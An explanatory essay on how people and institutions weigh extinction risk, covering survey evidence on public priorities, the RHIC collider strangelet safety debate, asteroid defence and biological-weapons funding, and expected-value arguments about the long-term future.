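If recovery is certain ($p = 0$) and 8.2 billion people are alive, the future has to be worth more than 4.9 billion lives. Someone who values it at 4 billion lives will give the same answer as someone who gives it no value. If there is a 30% chance that the survivors never recover, the future has to be worth more than 12.3 billion lives. At 50%, no value is high enough, because the smaller catastrophe is then as likely to destroy the future as to leave it intact.

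The plain version did not mention recovery, the reminder said it was possible, and the utopia version said it would happen. Some people may therefore have changed their answer because of what they learned about recovery from the 80% catastrophe, rather than because they cared more about the future. An experiment could rule this out by stating in every version that recovery would happen.

### Extinction prevention against other aims

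People can think extinction is terrible without wanting society to put its prevention first. When Americans are surveyed about extinction on its own, they give its prevention high priority. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans, found that respondents tended to want preventing extinction to have a higher priority than they thought the government gives it. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63% agreed.

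Yet when Coleman's team had another group rank eight issues, extinction came only sixth. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a similar pattern for artificial intelligence, where the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks the issue low compared with other issues.

People also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was 2.7 places for extinction. It would have been 2.3 if people had spread their answers evenly over all eight places, so many must have put extinction near the top or near the bottom, with more of them near the bottom.

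The other seven issues were mostly routine areas of government, such as healthcare, education and transport. Climate change, ecological decline and financial crises were not on the list, so the ranking doesn't show whether people would put extinction above or below such systemic harms. Coleman and colleagues say future surveys should compare extinction with other catastrophic risks.

The 185 Americans also said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Their median answer was 30%, while a sample of 143 people in China put the threshold at 40%. Even the lower threshold is very high, since a 30% chance of losing everyone now alive is an expected loss of nearly 2.5 billion lives.

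Among the Americans, 71% set the bar above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that the risk is too low for preventing extinction to come first. But 63% of all the Americans had agreed that it should come first, so at least 34% contradicted themselves.

One possible reason is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. A commenter on *The long-term future*, an attitude survey, warned that people often agree both with a statement and with one written to express the opposite view, and recommended asking about both. Coleman's survey didn't ask whether something else should be the highest priority, so the 63% may be too high.

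The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely the disaster would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The comparison was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer, and it lowered the median probability at which preventing extinction became the top priority from 20% to 9.5%.

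But their priorities hardly changed. Participants compared extinction prevention with five current issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another 568 Americans took part in an experiment on calculating expected loss. Researchers gave some of them 10 to 15 minutes of training, with practice questions, then told them to apply the method to extinction. The training barely changed participants' priorities or how likely they thought extinction had to be before it should come first. It did lower the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, so more of the trained participants thought extinction was too unlikely to come first.

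The untrained group in this experiment averaged −0.68 on the priority scale, favouring current issues, while people in the earlier experiment who had not seen the city question averaged +0.54, favouring extinction prevention. The two experiments took place only two months apart and used almost the same scale. Small differences in the questions or differences between the samples may explain the gap. Schubert's first survey also conflicts with the untrained group's result, because its participants thought it more important to fund work on extinction than areas such as education and health care.

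Because the results vary so much, no single ranking is good evidence of how much the public wants governments to spend. Coleman's article appeared in February 2026, but its surveys date from July 2022 to March 2024, and opinion may have changed since.

### Did people overlook the future?

Schubert and his co-authors think that many participants who read the plain version pictured the victims and overlooked what would be lost afterwards, so some people change their minds when they are reminded. If this is right, people underweight extinction by their own standards, which is a more serious criticism than saying that they disagree with Parfit.

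Alternatively, people may have thought about the long-term consequences and decided that harm to existing people matters most. On this view, the reminder works because people take it as a hint about the answer the researchers want. The researchers ask people to "remember" the long-term consequences, which they print in bold, but tell them nothing more about the billions who would die.

Some evidence suggests that people overlook the future. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This may mean careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view. But the link was weak in the American sample, with an odds ratio of 1.2, where 1 means no link. The paper gives 1.6 for the British sample, but the coefficient printed beside it implies about 1.16, so 1.6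 may be a misprint. People who score well on such tests may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy abstract arguments.

The reasons people endorse for thinking extinction would be bad also suggest that they care about the future. When Coleman and colleagues showed Americans a list of possible reasons, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern more than the people alive today. But the researchers supplied the list, so it may have reminded participants of the future, as Schubert's text did.

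*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence about people's values. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Their preference for the population with more total welfare was stronger when they were prompted to reflect. Anyone who holds these views would be inconsistent to ignore the loss of a happy future.

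However, the same participants also thought, strangely, that it was better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, The Unjournal's evaluation of the paper, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding about creating people and expected the answers to depend on which populations people were choosing between. Schubert's American participants were also lukewarm about whether an extra happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

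Among participants who read the reminder that extinction would leave humanity with no future, half of the British and 61% of the Americans still thought the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead was greater than the gap between 80% dead and extinction. This is the best evidence that people hold a considered view. These participants had passed an attention check, and though some may have skimmed the text, it is hard to believe that most of them overlooked its main point.

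The zebra and sterility results are less helpful, because they fit both explanations. Most people value individual humans more than individual zebras, so it makes sense for them to care relatively more about the survival of the species for zebras than for humans. Universal sterility would also harm the living. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to produce its food or nurse it, whereas an 80% catastrophe would leave at least some children. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore find universal sterility uniquely bad.

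The utopia version reminds people of the future, but it also changes the facts. Schubert's American participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and the text described a much better one. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad only if it would prevent a utopia may just think that a better future is worth more, and hasn't necessarily overlooked anything or followed a hint.

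The British results divide people into roughly equal quarters. About 23% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The reminder raised the share by 27 percentage points and the utopia by another 27, leaving 23% who still did not find extinction uniquely bad. This division is approximate because different people saw each version. If everyone who responded to the reminder had previously overlooked the future, such people would make up about a quarter of the British participants and a fifth of the Americans. The true figure could be lower if some people took the reminder as a hint about how to answer, or higher if a short paragraph isn't enough to make people think seriously about the future. This evidence suggests that most people who disagree with Parfit do so because of their values or what they expect the future to be like.

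### Evidence that would settle it

A simple test would add a reminder that pushes the other way. One group would read about the long-term future, another about the people who would die and the families they would leave behind, and a third would read both. If people had overlooked the future but were already thinking about the victims, only the text about the future should change their answers. Similar changes in opposite directions from the two texts would suggest that people were following hints or had no settled view.

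Researchers could also vary the length of the future while keeping the emphasis the same. One version might say that humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, and another that it would last a billion. A hint should work about equally well in both, while people who value the lost future should respond more to the longer one. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because people respond weakly to large numbers in general.

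It would help to ask people who read the plain version what they had been thinking about. Those who say they considered future generations, and still chose the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead, did not overlook them. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so the researchers should also repeat the original question a few weeks later without any reminder. People would probably remember a consideration they thought important, while the effect of a hint should fade.

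Surveys of priorities need to separate values from doubts about what anyone can achieve. Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* describes a small survey that separately measured "presentism" (giving priority to people alive now) and the belief that people have little power to influence the future. Both seemed important in predicting whether someone would rather work on the long-term future than on present injustices. In Coleman's survey, 92% of the 185 Americans thought humanity could reduce extinction risk at least slightly, but the researchers did not ask how large a reduction people thought governments could achieve.

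## Particle colliders, asteroids and engineered pandemics: how three extinction risks were assessed and funded

Survey answers may have little to do with how officials handle a particular danger. Since the 1990s, laboratories and governments have had to consider three dangers that could in theory kill everyone: a particle collider that might destroy the Earth, a very large asteroid, and a pandemic started with an engineered virus. A laboratory investigated the collider within months of the first headlines, and NASA has searched for asteroids for decades, although Wiener's theory that people neglect what they have never experienced predicts little attention for any of the three. The treaty that bans biological weapons, however, has only a handful of staff.

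### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the machine might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on collider risks, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm this fear but raised a worse one by adding that the collider might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He called a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records a surge of media inquiries after his comments. The *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

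Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think this might make it more stable than an ordinary nucleus. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would attract electrons around it as any nucleus does. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

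In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (revised 2000), Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues argued that a disaster required four unlikely things to be true at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small pieces of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. They thought the last condition was especially implausible because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, and they repeated a comparison to making an ice cube in a furnace. A model that they thought greatly overstated the danger put the probability that the collider would ever make a dangerous strangelet at about $2 \times 10^{-35}$.

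They dismissed two other disasters more quickly. They didn't expect black holes, because gravity in the collisions would be at least $10^{22}$ times too weak to compete with the nuclear force. They also considered whether a collision might shift empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. To assess this risk, they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space and sometimes hit each other. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions have already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would add about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years, so the chance that it would cause the first such disaster is below about $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

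### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays also provide evidence about strangelets. They have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, and since it has no atmosphere, they strike its rocks directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about $10^{28}$ times. Most strangelets made this way would break apart before they came to rest, so the reviewers cut the number by a factor of a million, to $10^{22}$. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably no more than about one per $10^{22}$ collisions. Multiplying this by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives a bound for the whole experiment:

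$$10^{-22} \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 2 \times 10^{-11}$$

This bound assumes that iron collisions at fairly low energy are at least as likely to make strangelets as gold collisions at RHIC's energy. The reviewers had theoretical reasons to believe this, but the bound weakens to $10^{-5}$ if only collisions at RHIC's higher energy are counted. If those collisions must also involve gold nuclei, too few have happened on the Moon for its survival to set any limit.

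Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out another weakness. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target on the Moon, so whatever it creates keeps moving forward at very high speed and probably smashes into other nuclei. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. RHIC might therefore produce slow, intact strangelets even if cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon never could.

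To close this gap, the three physicists looked at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until some of that gas formed a new star. They would then consume the star from inside, in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that number by half. From this the physicists calculated a chance of less than $10^{-19}$ per collision. At $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, the chance is less than $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year, or $2 \times 10^{-8}$ over ten years. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

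This argument has a gap too. A strangelet might survive for more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest and start growing in a laboratory, but decay long before it could become part of a star. Kent (2000) examined several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. In their revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that no purely observational bound was fully satisfactory, but they considered the assumptions behind the loopholes contrived and said their case for safety rested on the theoretical arguments. Kent agreed that the loopholes did not affect those arguments.

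### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the assessments had a more basic problem, which was that nobody had asked how small the risk needed to be. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper he first circulated in 2000, multiplied the bounds by the number of people who would die. World population was then about 6 billion, so the bound from the stars gives

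$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120 \text{ expected deaths}$$

The same calculation for the other bounds shows how much depends on the assumptions:

| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: low-energy iron collisions count | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.12 |
| Stars: only slow strangelets from gold-like nuclei count | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 120 |
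| Moon: only gold counts, at low energy | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron counts, only at RHIC's energy | $10^{-5}$ | 60,000 |
| Moon: only gold counts, at RHIC's energy | none | no limit below 6 billion |

Kent argued that Brookhaven would never have received permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, the expected death toll if the bound of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ is multiplied by the world's population. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number at ten or fewer. In standard risk analysis, a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as the certain loss of its expected value, so he concluded that the bound couldn't justify the experiment on its own. Álvaro De Rújula, who had helped to calculate the bound, told *New Scientist* that multiplying it by the world's population was "absurd".

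The first version of the Brookhaven review was much more vulnerable to this criticism. Its bounds were ten times weaker, and it described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Kent later guessed at how the mistake was made. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be about $e^{-10{,}000}$, or practically zero. The fact that the Moon is still there therefore looks extremely reassuring. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon should have received only one dangerous strangelet, and its chance of surviving would be $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so its survival does little to rule out a risk of that size.

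After Kent complained, the authors removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Kent's figures are upper bounds, not predictions of 120 deaths or any other number. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero. He deliberately left the theoretical arguments aside, and a reader who finds them conclusive has no reason to worry about a weak bound. His criticism applies to people who said the astronomical evidence was reassuring by itself.

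Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below one in a million a year. An accident of this kind might kill about five people. Kent reasoned that a risk of killing 6 billion should be about a billion times smaller, or $10^{-15}$ a year. The bound from the stars, $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year, is two million times higher than that. But the policy can also be read as limiting the risk to each individual. The collider then passes easily, because the risk to any one person is 500 times below the limit. The two readings give opposite results because only Kent's depends on how many people would die together.

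Kent also counted future generations to reach his strictest limit on acceptable risk, $10^{-22}$ a year. He assumed that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years and that each would live for a century, which makes $10^{17}$ lives. This made the loss ten million times larger, so the acceptable risk became ten million times smaller. Kent called this step controversial, and his case against the original review doesn't depend on it.

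The press took up the collider risk even though the disaster existed only in theory, and the laboratory responded, so the case is a poor example of people ignoring a risk because it has never happened. Kent found that physicists made an error in weighing the loss. They treated a probability that would be negligible for one person as negligible for the whole species, much as participants in the experiments on birds and drinking water responded weakly to the number of victims.

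### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small calculated probability raises another difficulty, because the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this with a simple formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

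A safety report estimates only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is correct. Suppose this estimate is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

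Mistakes of this kind are fairly common. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make such mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

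The argument from the stars needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%. If such an error left even a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, it would add $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to the risk, more than the bound itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the bigger machine that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was completing in 2008. It suggests that the chance of an error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider could be as high as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

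It is hard to choose a value for $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. In their example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes the correction disappear. Jaffe and colleagues had already argued that an assumption which invalidates the evidence from the Moon doesn't make strangelets any more likely. If a proof of safety fails, people are left with whatever probability they believed before they read it, which could be very small for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true. Ord and colleagues have shown that nobody should quote one in a billion as the risk, but not that one in a million is a better estimate.

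Using several independent arguments reduces the problem, because they are unlikely to all fail together. CERN had three arguments that black holes made in its collider would be harmless. First, they should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they lost their charge, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true chance is probably higher.

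Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in the reasoning about its safety in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Earlier assessments had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk without allowing for the fact that we could only be observing from a planet that had survived. They used the Earth's relatively late formation to correct for this bias and calculated that planet-destroying natural catastrophes happen at most once per billion years. From this they derived a bound for accelerators of $10^{-12}$ a year, which is lower than the one from the stars, so the flaw didn't reveal any new danger. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that the correction also contained a fundamental error. It worked only if whatever destroys planets would also have stopped them from forming, which isn't plausible for most of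 the disasters in question.

### Asteroids

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven proposed judging colliders by an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent cited a 1994 estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that humanity would survive an impact, he put the extinction risk at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$ a year. He rejected the test because a company that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He also noted that the asteroid risk is avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids.

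With 8.2 billion people, an extinction risk of $10^{-8}$ a year amounts to 82 expected deaths a year, and $10^{-9}$ to about 8. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year. No asteroid is known for certain to have killed anyone in modern times, although one about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. There is nonetheless a large and well-established programme to prevent asteroid impacts.

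This was largely because the danger was easy to see and understand. Craters show that large objects have hit the Earth, and in July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 leave dark marks as wide as the Earth on Jupiter. Politicians could now see what an impact looked like without anyone having died. In 1998, two Hollywood films about impacts came out, and NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across.

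The search could also be finished. There are only about a thousand asteroids of that size near the Earth, and astronomers can calculate each one's path decades ahead, so they could tell Congress how many they had found and how many were left. This first step was cheap because it used ordinary telescopes. NASA spent only a few million dollars a year on the search in the 2000s, and by about 2011 it had found more than 90% of the asteroids.

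In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the main existential risks have changed, Ord distinguishes between lowering a risk by acting and discovering that it was lower than people had feared. The money spent searching for asteroids mainly did the second, since finding an asteroid doesn't change its orbit. According to Broad and Metz, NASA now puts the risk this century of an impact that would endanger humanity's existence at "essentially zero", and sees little reason for concern for at least a thousand years. The long-run average risk hasn't changed, but astronomers now know where most of the largest asteroids are. The search also makes it possible to act, because a deflection mission needs years of warning. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

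NASA's spending on planetary defence had grown to more than $100 million a year by the early 2020s. Most of that growth came after astronomers had found nearly all the asteroids that could plausibly threaten humanity. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it had found fewer than half by the deadline. A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city or devastate a region, but it couldn't cause extinction. Much of the current budget therefore pays for protection against large local disasters, so it would be misleading to count it all as spending on extinction risk.

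*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, notes that asteroid risk estimates rest on relevant data and fairly well-established models, though these are still imperfect for predicting existential catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate how often a ten-kilometre object hits Earth much more confidently than anyone can predict whether the survivors would recover.

### Engineered pandemics

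Nobody can count dangerous viruses that haven't been made yet. The best-known estimate, from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), is a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years. Ord gave 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, as Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* reported when the book came out. His figure for nuclear war is far below the 5% that Shulman and Thornley took from him, because a nuclear war could kill billions without permanently ending humanity's prospects.

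These numbers are one philosopher's judgement, whereas a forecasting tournament combines the views of many people. Ord warned that they were meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The forum post expresses doubt that even this much precision is justified, and notes that the uncertainty is lopsided for the larger estimates. The true risk could be a hundred times lower than 1 in 30, but it can't be a hundred times higher, since that would exceed 100%. Broad and Metz report that knowledgeable scientists rate the chance of a pandemic that kills most of humanity as low, if not zero. They cite Ord's 3% in support, although 3% is hard to call low.

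Broad and Metz also refer to a "recent blog post" in which Ord updated his estimates. This appears to be *The Precipice Revisited*, which he delivered in February 2024, more than two years before they wrote about it in September 2026. It contains no new numbers. Ord said that he had rounded his original figures, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer following the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and artificial intelligence, he saw large changes in both directions.

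On pandemics, he was encouraged that researchers had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years. He was also hopeful about machines that can identify any virus in a sample from its genetic material, and about filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air. But he worried that language models might help more people learn to make dangerous viruses, and that scientists were still making viruses more transmissible or deadly to study them. He said credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

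There is little direct evidence on deliberate biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) describes successful attacks as exceedingly rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told the site that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence will supply the expertise, but no attack of the kind they describe has happened, and the article concludes that their warnings rest on limited evidence.

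Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. This is some evidence of what an engineered virus might do to a population with no immunity, but weak evidence that one could cause extinction, since even the epidemics that followed the European conquest left survivors.

### Spending on biological prevention

How much governments spend on preventing a pandemic that could cause human extinction depends on which programmes are counted. The world spends roughly $10 trillion a year on health, nearly all of it on treating and preventing existing diseases. National biodefence programmes are far smaller, though the United States alone spends billions of dollars a year on vaccines, stockpiles and research against anthrax, smallpox and similar threats. Little of this spending is designed for a virus that could threaten the whole species.

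The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. In *The Precipice*, Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Its support office in Geneva had three permanent staff until member states agreed in 2022 to add a fourth, and the convention has no inspectors. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, although chemical weapons could not realistically cause extinction.

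The convention's budget is a poor measure of total effort because most work to prevent biological threats happens inside national governments. Health spending can also reduce the risk unintentionally. Ord favours clean indoor air partly because it would cut colds and flu every year as well as slow a new pandemic. An official could reasonably record the cost of better ventilation as health spending, pandemic prevention or building maintenance. Ord's broader claim, which Axios repeated, was that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks. Whether that is true also depends on which of these budgets are counted.

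### Why the three were treated differently

| | Estimated risk | Yearly money | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC collider | Below $2 \times 10^{-8}$ over ten years (Dar and colleagues, 1999), but with no firm limit on the worst assumptions | No standing budget; one panel of four physicists in 1999 | Strong theory, and astronomical data with loopholes |
| Asteroids | About 1 in a million per century for a ten-kilometre impact (1994 estimate cited by Kent); "essentially zero" this century (NASA, reported by Broad and Metz in 2026) | More than $100 million at NASA by the early 2020s, much of it for smaller asteroids | Craters, measured orbits and well-tested models |
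| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 over a hundred years (Ord, 2020) | About $1.4 million for the Biological Weapons Convention (2020); billions for national biodefence, mostly against lesser threats | One author's judgement, with very few attacks to learn from |

The response to COVID-19 suggests that a lack of precedent isn't the main reason extinction risks are neglected. If it were, engineered pandemics should have fared best of the three, since COVID-19 killed millions of people only a few years ago. In March 2020 Ord told Axios that humanity learns by trial and error, but only while it "can still feel the sting of the last error", which would make the years after COVID-19 the ideal time to prepare for something worse. Four years later he reported that spending on defence against future pandemics had been "disappointingly weak" in Britain and even worse in the United States. Biosecurity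 experts had expected a panic followed by neglect, but in his view there hadn't even been a panic.

Someone who blames the lack of precedent could reply that COVID-19 was a precedent only for a pandemic that kills well under 1% of humanity. People may have prepared for a repeat of it, as residents of flood plains seem to prepare for the largest flood they remember. The contrast with chemical weapons also supports this view, since poison gas has killed many soldiers and civilians, and the treaty against it has more than a hundred times as many staff as the treaty against biological weapons.

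But inspectors can also check for chemical weapons more easily than for biological ones. They can visit the sites where tonnes of chemical weapons are stored, count the weapons and watch the sites being emptied, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous virus in a small room, with equipment that it also uses to develop vaccines. Asteroids resemble chemical weapons in this respect, because astronomers could list them and report their progress. Officials who fund a search for a thousand asteroids know when it is finished, but they may never know whether money spent on preventing an engineered pandemic made any difference.

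Organised interests also affect which risks are assessed and funded. Astronomers wanted to run surveys, NASA already existed to pay for them, and nobody had a reason to object. Brookhaven needed a safety review to start an expensive machine without a public outcry. This helped get the risk assessed quickly, but it also meant that the laboratory chose the reviewers of its own project, which Kent considered a serious fault. Support for biological prevention is harder to organise. Stricter rules would burden scientists who study dangerous viruses and companies that don't want inspectors to see their trade secrets, while the benefits would be spread across the whole population rather than concentrated in a particular group.

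Ord's account of nuclear weapons suggests how much can depend on a single funder. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and its withdrawal forced experts to leave the field. Funding collapsed even though nuclear war has a vivid precedent in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Ord thought the danger was rising at the time.

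Three cases can't properly separate these explanations, because the dangers differ in too many ways. They are evidence against the idea that a lack of precedent alone causes neglect, since asteroids and strangelets both received attention without having killed anyone. Measurability and organised support explain more of the pattern. Low cost explains why the asteroid search began so easily, but cost can't explain why governments gave so little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which would be cheap to expand.

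The comparison suggests that spending has little to do with expected loss. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics is about 1 in 3,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be 2.7 million expected deaths a year, against 82 from asteroids on the higher estimate. Even if Ord's figure were a thousand times too high, engineered pandemics would still account for about 33 times as many expected deaths as asteroids. This doesn't prove that any particular biological programme deserves more money, because nobody has measured how much another million dollars would reduce the risk. The results of asteroid spending are easier to measure, since a government can count the asteroids a new telescope finds.

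## How much the future counts: a calculation and its assumptions

The figure of 2.7 million expected deaths a year from engineered pandemics includes only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent a potentially vast number of future people from existing. Some philosophers conclude that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else people could do.

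Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumes that the Earth could support at least a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes $10^{18}$ years of life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

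$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

Nick Bostrom thinks the future could hold at least $10^{52}$ lives if humanity's descendants settled other star systems and ran human minds on computers. With numbers this large, he suggests, the tiniest cut in existential risk could be worth more than the certainty of saving a billion people. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

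Bostrom puts a number on the future lost in Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. In this argument, he assumes that lives are usually good, that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. He also assumes that once humanity avoids the catastrophe, it will survive for the rest of those billion years.

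### A future that humanity can still lose

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions that last assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). People who survive this century will face new dangers in every century after it. Thorstad accepts Bostrom's assumptions about value for the sake of argument and uses a simple model that he credits to Ord.

In this model every century has the same value, $v$, if humanity survives to the end of it, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

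$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk in every century is 1 in 6, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, the future is worth only $5v$. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the future is worth $999v$.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. If humanity survives, it has this century's value plus the expected future after it, which together come to $v + v(1-r)/r = v/r$. The programme is therefore worth

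$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.1v$ whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. When the risk is high, the programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but humanity is also likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects exactly offset each other. Eliminating this century's risk is worth $v$, the value of one extra century.

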